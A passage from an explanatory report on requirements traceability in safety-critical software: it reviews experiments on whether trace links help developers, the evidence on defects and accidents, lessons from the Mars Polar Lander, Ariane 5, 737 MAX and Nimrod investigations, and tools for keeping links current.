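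Good links reduce this cost, because the team can use them to find what it must recheck. If the links are out of date, the team has to search by hand or recheck far more than the change affects. A company that saved money on its links during development may then spend more on every later correction. Freezing the software keeps the links accurate, since nobody is changing the code they point to, but it also leaves any known faults in the product.

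The FDA officials' complaint about poor documentation suggests that some companies change the software without updating the records. These changes may improve the product but weaken the evidence that it is safe.

Open-DO, a European initiative on developing safety-critical software, proposes assessing the evidence continuously during development, so that a change would require a small update instead of a new round of assessment. The companies in Steghöfer and colleagues' focus group similarly want to be able to show at any time that their systems comply. Software can repeat many of the checks on links after every change, but a safety analyst would still have to decide whether waiting for two readings is better for patients than waiting for three.

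## Does traceability make software better or safer?

Traceability links take a lot of work to create and maintain, so it matters whether they improve the software or only its documentation. People easily confuse three claims: that links help with particular tasks, that well-traced software has fewer defects, and that traceability prevents accidents. Experiments support the claim about tasks fairly well. The evidence on defects is a correlation with several possible explanations, and there is almost no direct evidence on accidents.

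### Do links help people do their work?

In *Do developers benefit from requirements traceability* (2015), Patrick Mäder and Alexander Egyed tested whether traceability links help people maintain software. They asked 71 people to redo real maintenance tasks from two software projects, half of the tasks with links and half without. With links, participants finished a task 24% faster on average and produced 50% more correct solutions.

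*Benefits from requirements traceability when maintaining software systems*, an article by itemis, a company that sells traceability tools, gives more detail. The two projects were GanttProject, a scheduling program, and iTrust, a web application for medical records. Each had four tasks, drawn from bug reports and a change to the specification. Participants with links could click on one to open the relevant file with the linked code highlighted. Over 461 attempts, the average time was 889 seconds without links and 678 with them, and the share of fully correct solutions was 50% without links and 74% with them.

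Participants sketched their solutions on paper so that the researchers could measure problem solving separately from programming skill. Nobody could compile or run the sketches. On a real project, testing would catch some of the wrong solutions, so the advantage of having links may be smaller in finished software. Programmers today can also ask an AI assistant where to look, which the group without links couldn't do.

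The researchers supplied the links, so the time savings don't account for the time needed to record them. Heindl and Biffl found that recording links to individual methods takes about 45 minutes per requirement. A team that saves 211 seconds per task would need about 13 maintenance tasks on each requirement to recover that time, even if the links needed no upkeep. Most requirements probably never get that many. The gain in correctness is a better reason to record links, because a wrong change to an infusion pump can do far more harm than the loss of a few minutes.

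Mäder and Egyed's *Do Software Engineers Benefit from Source Code Navigation with Traceability?*, an earlier account of the work with 52 participants, reports that people benefited from links immediately, without training. However, some participants in the larger experiment found the links confusing and asked for comments to explain them. FDA reviewers had much the same difficulty with manufacturers' matrices.

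Working out what a change will affect is harder than fixing a known bug. Javed and Zdun (2014), in *The Supportive Effect of Traceability Links in Change Impact Analysis*, gave 107 software architecture students at the University of Vienna seven proposed changes and 90 minutes to list every component and class that each change would affect. All the students had the source code and three pages of documentation, and a randomly chosen half also had links from components to classes. The graders didn't know which group each student was in.

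| Experiment | Measure | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mäder and Egyed, 71 people | Correct solutions | 50% | 74% |
| Javed and Zdun, smaller system, 51 students | Affected items that students found | 39% | 63% |
| | Listed items that were right | 54% | 69% |
| Javed and Zdun, larger system, 56 students | Affected items that students found | 29% | 59% |
| | Listed items that were right | 33% | 64% |

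Links helped more on the larger system, where it is harder to find the right code by reading. But even with links, students missed about two in five of the affected items. A pump maker couldn't accept that rate for a change to the air monitor. Professionals who knew the system might do better, although Javed and Zdun say they found no significant effect of experience in their earlier experiments. They also acknowledge that the tasks could have favored the group with links.

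A safety assessor more often has to decide whether a design meets a requirement. In *Traceability and SysML design slices to support safety inspections*, Briand, Falessi and colleagues (2014) tested a method that uses links to reduce a large design model to a "slice", the part relevant to one safety requirement. For SW-2, which requires the pump's motor to stay stopped until a nurse acknowledges the alarm, a slice might include the air monitor, the alarm button and the motor controller but not the battery display.

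Shiva Nejati, one of the researchers, described the experiment in a 2015 talk, *Model-based design inspection based on traceability information models and design slicing*. The team planted faults in a design and divided master's students into two groups. Both received the full design, and one also received the relevant slices. The students with slices judged the design correctly more often, were unsure less often and spent less effort.

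Of these experiments, this one is the closest to safety work, but it tested links together with software that makes good use of them. An inspector with only a trace matrix might gain much less. The inspector also depends on the links being complete. If nobody had linked SW-2 to the alarm button, the slice could leave out the faulty part of the design.

The effort can be modest if a team is selective about what it traces. In a case study on software that connects control modules to hardware, Nejati reports that the team spent about 40 person-hours modeling the design and recorded 65 links for 30 safety-relevant requirements. Slicing then removed about half of the steps in the activity diagrams and 70% of the operations in the structural ones. Briand and colleagues consider traceability worthwhile only if it gives a significant advantage for particular goals. Similarly, *The Benefits of Pre-Requirements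 Specification Traceability* (2022), a survey of practitioners, found that the benefits of linking requirements back to their origins depend strongly on the people, their tasks and the project.

### Do better-traced projects have fewer defects?

If people with traceability links make fewer mistakes, their software should have fewer defects. Rempel and Mäder looked for this effect in 24 medium to large open-source projects in *Preventing Defects* (2017). For each component, they measured how well the existing links supported a given development activity, such as finding the code for a requirement, and compared this with the number of defects.

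They analyzed the data with a multilevel Poisson regression, a model for counts that allows some projects to have more defects overall. More complete links went with a lower defect rate for three of the four activities they studied. In the proceedings edited by Antoniol and colleagues, Mäder summarizes the result as showing that traceability "significantly affects" the defect rate. Statistical significance means that chance is an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't mean that the effect is large or that the links caused it.

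Disciplined teams may both record more links and make fewer mistakes. Suppose a careful team and a hurried team each write 100 components. The careful team has one defect per component and links 80 of its components well. The hurried team has three defects per component and links only 20 well. Even if links have no effect on defects, the well-linked components will average 1.4 defects, 46% fewer than the average of 2.6 for the others.

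Allowing for differences between projects removes much of this problem, but the same problem can arise within a project. An experienced developer may write better code and keep better records. Simple requirements are easier both to implement correctly and to link.

The defect counts may be unreliable too. Researchers often assign a defect to a component by looking for the bug report's number in the developer's description of the fix. *A Case Study of Bias in Bug-Fix Datasets* (2010) cites earlier work which found that more severe bugs are less likely to be linked to source code. Studies that rely on such records could therefore undercount the defects that matter most for safety. The undercount could also hide a benefit of traceability, because developers who neglect links in general may leave many of their defects out of the count.

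The experiments make it likely that links cause at least part of the difference. People who had links chose the right code more often, and some of that advantage very likely carries over to finished software. To find out how much, researchers could randomly choose which components of a new project get detailed links and count the defects in each group. Such a study would be expensive, and a maker of certified software could hardly leave half of its product untraced.

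Tool vendors have much larger datasets. Jama Software's *Requirements Traceability Measured & Benchmarked for the First Time* reports that, across more than 40,000 projects, higher scores on the company's own traceability measure correlated with faster testing and faster detection of defects. The company sells traceability software, and the correlation has the same possible explanations as Rempel and Mäder's. Faster detection also doesn't mean that the software had fewer defects.

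Most recent academic research has not focused on whether traceability makes software better or safer. *An Empirical Study on the Impact of Normalized Use-Case Specifications on Traceability* (2026) begins by asserting that traceability helps to guarantee quality and significantly reduces maintenance costs, but its experiments measure how accurately software can recover missing links. The 2026 survey *SoK* criticizes researchers across the field for often optimizing links for statistical performance without defining who will use them or what value they will provide.

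### Do links prevent accidents?

Fewer defects wouldn't necessarily mean fewer accidents, because most defects are harmless and some accidents involve software that does exactly what its requirements specify. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway (2015) report on a workshop they organized in 2014 to discuss a broader question, how to find out whether software safety standards work. They argue that relying on a standard without knowing whether it works is an experiment, and that without careful data collection it is an unplanned one.

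There is no agreed definition of what it means for a standard to "work". Graydon and Holloway describe several possibilities. A standard might reduce uncertainty about the software, prevent specific mistakes, make developers more competent or keep out incompetent ones, or give certifiers the power to insist on improvements. If traceability links work by making developers think about hazards, a team that assembles its matrix just before submission gets little benefit. But even a late matrix could help if the links work by giving certifiers something to check.

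Counting accidents would be the most direct test of whether traceability makes software safer, but accidents are too rare. Suppose that poorly traced software causes two fatal accidents per 100 million flight hours and well-traced software causes one, and that two fleets, one with each kind of software, each fly 10 million hours a year. After ten years, we would expect two accidents in the poorly traced fleet and one in the well-traced fleet. But there would be about a 39% chance that the well-traced fleet had at least as many accidents as the other. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would have to wait more than 200 years.

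There is also no good comparison group. Civil aircraft software whose failure could be serious normally has traceability links, because DO-178C requires them. Level D software has fewer links than Level A, but it also has fewer tests and reviews, and its failures do much less harm. Graydon and Holloway mention John McDermid's proposal to find out whether standards work better at higher levels, which researchers could study through fault and incident reports. Even a clear result wouldn't separate the effect of the links from the effects of everything else that changes between levels. Comparing industries is no easier, because cars and aircraft differ in far more than their standards.

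Faults and minor incidents are more common than accidents, so researchers could learn from them sooner. But companies are reluctant to release their records, and they count defects differently. One company may log every defect it finds, while another logs only those left after the first round of testing. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect and anonymize the data.

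Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini (2014), in *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness*, point out that good safety-critical software isn't expected to fail in operation at all. They propose starting from how confident assessors can be that the software has no faults. If that confidence is justifiably 95%, the chance that a software fault never causes a failure is at least 95%, however long the software is in use. Trace links would then be valuable to the extent that they justify more confidence. It is difficult to show that the 95% is right, so Rushby and colleagues want to test the theory experimentally.

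Researchers can also assess a standard one technique at a time. The experiments on traceability links do this, and they can show cause and effect, which accident statistics can't. But Graydon and Holloway warn that a standard's value may not equal the sum of the values of its techniques, because a technique may work only in combination with others. For example, links from requirements to tests are of little use if nobody reviews the tests.

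They also cite some evidence that mistakes in requirements are a bigger problem than mistakes in code. If so, links from requirements to code can address only the smaller problem. Links from hazards to requirements could do more, but none of the experiments above tested whether these links help people notice a missing or dangerous requirement.

### The safety record of certified avionics

Defenders reply that the standards have worked in practice. Graydon and Holloway quote one researcher's claim that standards-based approaches have "lowered accident rates dramatically" in aviation and some other industries. They agree that aviation software has an excellent safety record, although software has contributed to deaths.

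They nevertheless find the argument unconvincing. Good records and safe operation may both result from the developers' care, and several people at the workshop thought that the best teams would still build safe software if the standards disappeared. Nobody has properly measured how closely compliance and safety are correlated. This would be hard because the standards have changed over the years and there are anecdotes of lenient assessors. A standard that suited older aircraft may also work less well for more complex, connected or autonomous software.

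The record does support the weaker conclusion that the system of assurance as a whole produces acceptable software for aircraft like those already flying. If a type of software has flown 300 million hours without causing a fatal accident, we can be about 95% confident that its rate of fatal accidents is below one per 100 million hours, provided that conditions stay much the same. A regulator can keep using the system as it is without knowing which part is responsible for that result.

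A regulator needs to know whether traceability makes software safer before changing the rules on it. Graydon and Holloway warn that a change that seems harmless could disrupt whatever has been keeping people safe. This is a good reason to be cautious about dropping the links between hazards, requirements and tests, even though nobody can show how many accidents they prevent. If a regulator stopped requiring them and they turned out to matter, the mistake could take decades to show up in accident figures.

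## What can a complete set of links miss?

Software can fail even if its makers have recorded every link their standard requires. The official investigations of Mars Polar Lander, Ariane 5 and the Boeing 737 MAX are detailed enough to show which mistakes better links could have exposed.

A failure of tracing occurs when a link is missing or leads to an out-of-date artifact, and a careful reader could find the gap in the records. A failure despite tracing occurs when the links are complete and accurate but a requirement is wrong or missing. Noticing this requires knowledge that may not be in the records, such as how a sensor behaves when a landing leg unfolds. Most of the accidents involved both kinds of failure.

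| Case | What went wrong | Absent link or check | Would better tracing have caught it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars Polar Lander | A clause of a system requirement never reached the software requirements | A link from that clause to a software requirement and a test | Probably, if the team had traced each clause separately |
| Ariane 5, alignment function | A function that only Ariane 4 needed kept running after liftoff | A link from the function's requirement to the reason for it | Possibly, but the project kept the function on purpose |
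| Boeing 737 MAX | Boeing extended a function to low speeds without updating its safety assessment | A link from the revised requirements and their assumptions to the assessment | It would have raised the question, but Boeing already had an answer, and it was wrong |
| Ariane 5, shutdown rule | The software obeyed a requirement to shut down after any error | A review of the requirement itself, and a realistic test | No |

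### Mars Polar Lander

NASA lost Mars Polar Lander during its descent to Mars on December 3, 1999. In the main account, the Jet Propulsion Laboratory's *Report on the Loss of the Mars Polar Lander and Deep Space 2 Missions* (2000), a review board found compelling evidence that the engines shut down too early. But the lander sent no data during the descent, so nobody can rule out other causes, according to testimony in SpaceNews' *Testimony Before the House Science Committee*. MPIAT, a second official review, considered an early shutdown almost certain if the lander reached the final phase of its descent.

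Each of the lander's three legs had a magnetic sensor that signaled contact with the ground. The legs unfolded at an altitude of about 1,500 meters, and the jolt could make a sensor signal contact for 5 to 33 milliseconds. The software read each sensor every 10 milliseconds and recorded a touchdown after two consecutive readings of contact. The jolt could therefore cause a false record, which the software never cleared. At 40 meters, when the software began to act on recorded touchdowns, it would have stopped the engines, and the lander would have hit the ground at about 20 meters per second. Engineers prevented this on the next lander by adding one line of code.

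JPL compared the system requirements with the software requirements. The first system requirement had three clauses:

- Read the sensors 100 times a second.
- Start reading them before the lander enters the atmosphere, to keep the processor's workload constant.
- Do not use the data until the lander is 12 meters above the surface (later changed to 40).

The software requirements included the sampling rate but left out the third clause. Testers worked from those requirements, so nobody tested the clause on the software alone or on the whole system.

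A trace matrix with one row per numbered requirement wouldn't have shown the omission, because the first system requirement was linked to a software requirement. A matrix with a row for each clause would have shown it as an empty cell, so this was a tracing failure that could have been prevented with little effort.

Restoring the clause would probably have saved the lander, but the clause didn't mention false signals, and a programmer might have taken "use" to mean acting on the data, which the software already waited until 40 meters to do. JPL thinks a test of whether earlier data had any effect could have caught the error.

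The team also had information that never reached the requirements. A test of the legs on June 16, 1997, revealed the false signals. Two weeks later, the software team reviewed the touchdown code without the engineer responsible for the sensors, and nobody brought up the signals. No link could have helped, because nobody had yet written the requirement that the test result called for.

Even a link to the right test could have misled a reviewer. In June 1998, the team unfolded the legs on the complete spacecraft with the touchdown code running. Technicians had wired the sensors incorrectly because of an error in a drawing, so the software couldn't detect their signals. They corrected the wiring and checked it by pushing up on the footpads, but they didn't unfold the legs again. Engineers found the software fault by accident while testing the next lander. Someone pressed the simulated-touchdown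 button too early, let go, and was surprised when the engines later shut down.

### Ariane 5 and the function it didn't need

On June 4, 1996, the European rocket Ariane 5 broke up about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The project had taken this system from Ariane 4 almost unchanged.

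One of its functions aligned the instruments while the rocket stood on the launch pad. On Ariane 4, this function kept running for about 40 seconds after liftoff so that the launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold. The team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software.

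Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times faster than Ariane 4. A number related to that velocity became too large for the software to convert to an integer, and the backup unit shut down. The active unit failed in the same way about 0.05 seconds later. It then sent diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the nozzles to correct a deviation that hadn't happened, and aerodynamic forces tore the rocket apart.

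The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board praised the program for the "completeness and traceability of documents". Unlike the infusion pump's `purge_line()`, the alignment code had a requirement that someone could have found by tracing backwards. But the requirement was more than ten years old, and the reason for it no longer applied.

A link from the requirement to Ariane 4's countdown procedure would have given engineers a reason to reconsider the function when the procedure changed. They might still have kept it. The board presumes they thought it unwise to change software that worked well, a view that is often sensible. They would also have had to work out what the function would do on Ariane 5's trajectory.

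Another missing link was between unprotected code and the justification for leaving it unprotected. Engineers had found seven variables that could cause a conversion error. They protected only four, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that each of the other three either had a physical limit or a large safety margin, but they were wrong about the one that caused the failure. The board found no direct reference to this justification in the source code, and concluded that the volume of documents had hidden it from outside reviewers. With a link to it, a reviewer could have asked whether the margin still held for Ariane 5.

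### A correct link to the wrong requirement

The conversion error alone need not have destroyed the rocket. The specification required the inertial system's processor to report any error, save the details and shut down. Shutting down works for a random hardware fault, because a healthy backup can take over, but a backup that runs the same software has the same design error.

The board points out that the supplier was only following its specification. The links from the shutdown rule to the code and its tests could all have been correct, and the tests could all have passed. More links between the same artifacts wouldn't have helped, because someone had to ask whether shutting down was the right response to a software error. The board thought the unit should have kept sending its best estimate of the rocket's orientation.

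The specification also left out Ariane 5's trajectory, so nobody tested the unit under that rocket's flight conditions. A strict forward trace from the planned flight to the specification might have exposed this gap, but the project's partners had agreed to the omission and would have learned nothing new from an empty cell in the traceability matrix.

A realistic test of the whole system could have made up for the poor specification. The project planned to include the real inertial units in its flight simulations, but in 1992 decided to simulate their output instead. After the accident, investigators ran the units' software with the actual trajectory and reproduced the failure.

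### The 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both accidents involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that could push the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer on the tail. According to DW's *Boeing and FAA at fault over 737 MAX certification*, investigators suspected that MCAS had acted on readings from a single faulty angle-of-attack sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air.

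*Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the report of the Joint Authorities Technical Review, examines how the FAA certified the aircraft's flight controls. The review team came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. Boeing had analyzed the safety of MCAS using Revision C of the requirements, in which the function operated only at high speeds. Boeing added low-speed operation in Revision D during flight tests, and the FAA certified the aircraft with Revision E. The team found no documented risk, failure or safety analysis of the MCAS software after Revision C.

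Even if Boeing had linked each revision to the safety assessment, it might not have updated the assessment. Software could have flagged the assessment as out of date, much as in Agrawal and Cleland-Huang's drone example. But Boeing had already decided that high speed was the critical case, so it saw no need to revise the assessment when it added low speeds. Whoever reviewed the flag might have reached the same conclusion.

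Better links could still have helped the FAA challenge that answer. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had scattered its description of MCAS across several documents and that separate FAA groups had each received only part of it. The reviewers believed that more FAA involvement would probably have led to a safer design.

Boeing also recorded its assumptions in separate "coordination sheets" instead of its requirements database. The reviewers saw no obvious way for Boeing to check that these assumptions stayed valid as the design changed. One assumption was that pilots would take one second to recognize a malfunction and three more to respond correctly. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, so it would move about 1.1 degrees in those four seconds, which Boeing expected a pilot to overcome. Boeing also assumed that pilots would restore the aircraft's balance,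 or trim, after each activation, and that several activations would therefore be no worse than one. If pilots didn't restore the trim, the stabilizer movements could add up.

The pilots in the accidents didn't respond as Boeing had assumed. The reviewers found no studies to support the response times in the FAA's guidance, which was written for test pilots who know what malfunction to expect. A NASA study had found that airline pilots took substantially longer to respond. A link to Boeing's assumption would have let someone question the assumed response time, but wouldn't have corrected it.

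Traceability is only a small part of the explanation for these crashes. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) reports that a congressional committee also blamed a lack of transparency by Boeing's management and insufficient oversight by the FAA.

### Why a link can exist without satisfaction

Whether software satisfies a system requirement depends partly on how the rest of the world behaves. A trace link usually connects only the requirement and the software, so the traceability matrix may omit the assumptions made about the world.

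On Ariane 5, the alignment code relied on the horizontal velocity staying within a certain range. On the 737 MAX, Boeing relied on pilots trimming the aircraft after each activation. Joining a second drip below the infusion pump's air sensor would invalidate the team's assumption about where air can enter, without changing the code or its links.

A team can add assumptions to its matrix and link each one to the requirements that depend on it. This makes known assumptions easier to review, but it helps less with assumptions that seem too obvious to write down.

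Software can also meet the wording of a requirement without achieving its purpose. Mars Polar Lander's software was required to check each sensor before using its data and disregard any that appeared to have failed. It ran this check at 40 meters, and it passed a test with a sensor that stayed on permanently. But a sensor that had briefly given a false signal at 1,500 meters would have recovered by then, so the software would have marked it as healthy. Passing the test gave engineers some confidence in the code, even though the code could still destroy the lander.

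### Hazards that arise from interactions

Hazards that arise from interactions between components are particularly easy to leave off a team's list, because each component may meet all of its own requirements.

Suppose the pump gains a feature that briefly runs the motor backwards when the tube is blocked, to relieve the pressure. Suppose also that a second drip, joined to the tube below the air sensor, has run dry. The reversed motor could draw air from the second drip into the tube, then push it into the patient when it runs forwards again, without the air ever passing the sensor. The air monitor and the pressure feature both meet their requirements, and each could have a complete trace path from hazard to test.

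A team can't examine every combination of functions in equal depth. A pump with 40 functions has 780 pairs and 9,880 groups of three. Engineers have to use their knowledge of the product and its users to decide which combinations matter.

Boeing's analysis of angle-of-attack sensor failures shows how a reasonable shortcut can go wrong. Boeing analyzed only the worst case, in which the aircraft lost one sensor and the other gave false readings. It already considered this case catastrophic, so it didn't update the analysis after introducing MCAS. But one faulty sensor could both activate MCAS and set off warnings that might distract the pilots from the stabilizer's movement. The reviewers concluded that tests based on requirements may miss such chains of failures if the list of hazards is incomplete. Neither the tests nor the certification process identified the scenarios that led to the accidents.

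### The Nimrod Review and "paper safety"

Safety cases are supposed to bring out the assumptions and interactions that a matrix omits, but they can fail at this too, as a British military accident showed. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior lawyer, led the official inquiry, and its report was published as *The Nimrod Review*. The accident wasn't a software failure, but the review became the best-known criticism of treating safety cases as paperwork.

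Contractors prepared a safety case for the Nimrod in 2004 and 2005. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and safety cases*, recalls that it produced a lot of paper declaring the aircraft safe "when manifestly it was not". Haddon-Cave called the result a culture of "paper safety" at the expense of real safety. Such safety cases had faults including excessive length, obscure language, too little input from operators, and audits that checked only the process. People also compiled them by digging through old documents, and assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe.

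This last fault is probably the most serious, because people who already believe an aircraft is safe tend to look for documents that confirm it. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* reports that the Nimrod's safety case cost more than £3 million in consultancy fees. It also describes how the work became an exercise in documentation instead of analysis, and so failed to identify the potential for a catastrophic fire.

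Simple checks would have revealed some of the problems. Haddon-Cave found that the contractor had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", and a program could have counted those entries. But if the contractor had closed them all by citing old documents, the same program would have reported no problems, and the aircraft could still have caught fire.

If a pump's maker assumes that a new model is safe because the old one sold well, its team can copy the old links, update the labels and produce a complete trace matrix without looking for new hazards.

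Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases but recommended calling them "Risk Cases". Criticism of them has continued. Habli (2020) warns that the safety case community risks a "crisis of legitimacy" because it is unclear how closely its methods match actual practice. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) finds clear examples of good practice but many more of ineffective use.

### Was traceability ever supposed to catch these errors?

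Defenders of traceability can reply that it was never meant to show that requirements are right. Trace links mainly support verification, which means checking whether a product meets its requirements. Checking whether those are the right requirements is called validation, and it is done through hazard analysis, expert review and testing in realistic use. DO-178C leaves hazards to a separate safety assessment for much the same reason.

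The Mars Polar Lander investigation offers some support for this reply. After the loss, engineers found another serious error by drawing up a fault tree. The software was supposed to switch to a backup radio receiver after a certain time without commands. But after landing, it would start the timer only once it had received a command, so if the receiver had failed during the descent, the software would never make the switch.

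The requirements for this function closely resembled those of earlier missions, and the design reviews, code reviews and tests had all missed the error. Engineers found it through the fault tree because they began by asking how the lander could lose contact. JPL recommended considering a fault tree analysis before planning tests.

The other investigations also recommended better validation. The Ariane 5 board wanted complete simulations before every mission. It also wanted reviewers to "consider the substance of arguments, rather than check that verifications have been made". The 737 MAX reviewers recommended testing what happens when pilots don't behave as the designers assume.

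The reply is right about the Ariane 5 shutdown rule, but that doesn't excuse the missing links in other cases. Good validation is of little use if its results don't reach the people who write and test the software. Mars Polar Lander's systems engineers wrote a clause intended to protect against failed sensors and false signals, but it was lost before it reached the programmers. Similarly, safety analysts can't reassess a change to MCAS if nobody tells them about it.

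A team can't assume that another process will catch what the links miss. Mars Polar Lander's software reviews were well attended, and Ariane 5's review process had dealt with thousands of other problems. The builders of both also had little chance to learn from real use, because the first flight or landing was the one that failed. A pump maker, by contrast, can watch nurses set up the pump in a mock ward with no patient attached, and will probably see one of them eventually join a second drip below the sensor.

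## How do tools keep links current, and when does their output count as evidence?

Many gaps in trace data are clerical, such as when someone changes a requirement and nobody updates the test. Software can find a lot of these gaps and show people where to look for less obvious ones.

Suppose a clinician persuades the infusion pump's team to tighten SW-1, so that the software must command the motor to stop within 0.25 seconds of an air signal instead of 0.5. The code already meets the new limit, because it waits for only three sensor readings, 20 milliseconds apart. But the test, T-1, still allows 0.5 seconds, so a later version that took 0.4 seconds would pass it despite violating SW-1. The team needs to change the test and confirm that the code can stay as it is. Whether it remembers to do both depends partly on where it keeps its links.

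### Suspect links in a requirements database

Many companies keep their requirements in a database such as IBM DOORS or Siemens Polarion. Jane Cleland-Huang said in her talk at the Dagstuhl seminar, reported by Cleland-Huang and colleagues, that such tools typically let engineers create links by dragging and dropping, and mark a link as "suspect" whenever the artifact at either end changes.

When an engineer edits SW-1, the tool marks its links to the system requirement SYS-1, the low-level requirements LL-1 and LL-2, and the test T-1. Somebody then has to check whether each linked pair still agrees and clear the mark. The link from LL-2 to `stop_on_air()` stays unmarked because neither end has changed. If the review leads to an edit of LL-2, the tool marks that link too. The review therefore moves down the trace path one link at a time, and it stops early if someone clears a mark by mistake.

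A mark shows that an artifact changed, but not whether the change matters. Correcting a spelling mistake in SW-1 could produce the same marks as halving its time limit. At Zenuity, the car software supplier with more than 200,000 links, people would have to review more than 2,000 links a week if 1% became suspect each week. People with that many marks may start clearing them in batches, and the matrix will then look current even though nobody has compared the artifacts.

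### Tags on work items and code changes

Cleland-Huang thought it more promising to capture links as a by-product of ordinary work, for example by requiring developers to tag each work request with the associated code. The pump's team might open work item 318, "Tighten SW-1 to a quarter of a second". The tester changes T-1 and writes "318" in the description of the change, so a program can link SW-1 to the new version of the test. Adding the number takes a few seconds and gives the link a date.

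However, tags only record changes that someone made. If the tester forgets about T-1, there is no change to tag. If a programmer checks `stop_on_air()` and correctly leaves it alone, there is no tag either, unless the programmer adds a note to the work item. A reviewer who sees only the tags can't tell these situations apart.

People also leave tags out. At the telecommunications company Fucci and colleagues studied, only about 10% of issue reports named a code change. A tool can reject any change without a work item number, but a developer in a hurry can type the wrong number. Similarly, a label in a code comment can be misspelled or name a deleted requirement, and nothing reports an error.

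### Links in the development environment

Another approach is to show links in the tools programmers already use. The Eclipse Foundation's *Traceability Management Using Eclipse Capra for Safety and Security Assessments* describes Capra, an open-source extension to the Eclipse programming environment. Engineers can use it to link requirements in spreadsheets to design models and to code in languages such as C and Java. Capra stores links in its own database and can also read labels that programmers put in the code. Each team defines the kinds of link it needs.

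This is useful when several companies build one product with different tools. In a demonstration based on an automated driving application, the developers linked a safety claim to a hazard, a safety goal and a functional requirement, all three in Excel. They also linked the requirement to a component in one modeling tool and to a unit of executable software in another.

After SW-1 changed, the pump's programmer could display a graph of everything connected to it, including T-1. But the programmer would first have to know about the change and think to look. In 2020, Capra's developers were still working on partly automating the analysis of a change's effects.

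*CertiA360* (Dantas Macedo, Fernandes and Ferreira Ribeiro, 2025) proposes a tool for avionics teams that starts from the change request. The tool collects data from requirements databases, project management software and code repositories. When someone enters a request, it maps the changes needed across all the affected artifacts. The tool is a proof of concept, and its developers were still evaluating it on real aerospace projects.

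### Links that break the build

In *ReqToCode*, Thorsten Schlathölter proposes making the links part of the program. A generator reads the requirements database and writes a small piece of code, called a Traceable, for each requirement. The programmer refers to SW-1's Traceable inside `stop_on_air()`, and the tester refers to it in T-1. The compiler checks these references as it checks any other name in the program, so the build fails if one refers to a requirement that doesn't exist.

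If the team retires requirement SW-1, the generator first marks its Traceable as deprecated, and programmers see a warning wherever the code refers to it. After a grace period, the generator deletes the Traceable, and code that still refers to it stops compiling. Someone then has to remove the reference, point it to another requirement or object to the deletion.

Tightening SW-1 wouldn't break the build, because its name would stay the same. For such changes, the tool compares dates. In one of Schlathölter's examples, a requirement changed on February 18, 2026, but the code that refers to it last changed on January 29, so the tool reports that the two may no longer agree. It also reports code that has changed since its requirement did. One date is nearly always later than the other, so a tool that compared only these dates would flag almost every link. To avoid this, the team would also need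 to record when somebody last confirmed that the requirement and code agreed.

The compiler can't detect a missing reference, so `purge_line()`, the function with no requirement, would compile without a warning. A programmer could also refer to SW-1 in unrelated code. Schlathölter acknowledges both limits. However, the tool can list the requirements that have no reference in the code or the tests, for any past version. This would help if a hospital reported a problem with a pump sold three years ago.

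Schlathölter has used the method to develop Ariadne, a tool that implements it. This shows that the mechanism works, but not that a large team under deadline pressure would keep adding the references.

### Learning from earlier changes

All these tools depend on links that people have recorded, and some useful links are in records that nobody thinks of as trace data. *Advancing Trace Recovery Evaluation* (2016) describes a large power and automation company whose engineers must complete a form before correcting an error in safety-critical software. Six of the form's 13 questions ask for trace links, such as which library items the change affects. The engineers also list the requirements involved and the tests to rerun. Each completed form therefore links requirements to tests, and the company builds up a large collection over the years.

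Markus Borg and colleagues built a tool called ImpRec to reuse this kind of information at an automation company. When a new issue report comes in, ImpRec suggests artifacts other than source code that the fix may affect. The researchers tested it by simulating the arrival of 12 years of past issue reports. Two development teams then used it, and the developers said in interviews that it was valuable.

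According to Borg's summary at the Dagstuhl seminar, ImpRec's top ten suggestions contained about 40% of the artifacts that a change affected. If a correction to the pump affected five documents, the list would contain two of them on average, along with eight that the engineer could ignore. The list would help an engineer who might have missed one of those two, but relying on it alone would be dangerous because it would leave out the other three.

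The researchers probably took the true impact from the company's own records. If so, the test would wrongly count an affected artifact as unaffected if engineers had always overlooked it, and ImpRec might learn to omit it too. Borg said more research was needed on how to retrain such a tool once it is in use and how to adapt safety-critical processes to it.

### Following a change up to the safety case

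Most of these tools trace requirements to code and tests, but a safety analyst needs to know whether a change weakens the argument that the product is safe. Agrawal and Cleland-Huang cite a study in which safety experts reported having no effective way to manage changes to a safety case.

Their proposal for following changes up to the safety case, illustrated with the emergency-response drones, builds on SAFA, a tool that retrieves artifacts from systems such as DOORS, Jira and GitHub. SAFA starts from a high-level requirement and draws a tree of the design, code and tests beneath it. It then compares this tree with an earlier version and shows additions in green, deletions in red and modifications in blue.

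For the pump, SW-1 and T-1 would appear in blue. The tool would follow their links through the fault tree to the safety case diagram, where the analyst would see a warning beside goal G3 (the software stops the motor in time).

A stricter time limit should make G3 easier to defend, so the analyst could probably dismiss this warning quickly. But SAFA shows all changes, and Agrawal and Cleland-Huang list distinguishing harmless changes from harmful ones as an open problem. If many warnings were harmless, analysts would face the same difficulty as engineers with thousands of suspect links. In 2023, the two researchers were still extending SAFA to include fault trees and safety cases.

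### When does a tool need qualification?

A team can use any of these tools as an aid without having to prove that it works. If the team relies on a tool's output instead of doing a check that a standard requires, it must show that the tool is trustworthy enough for that use. This process is called tool qualification.

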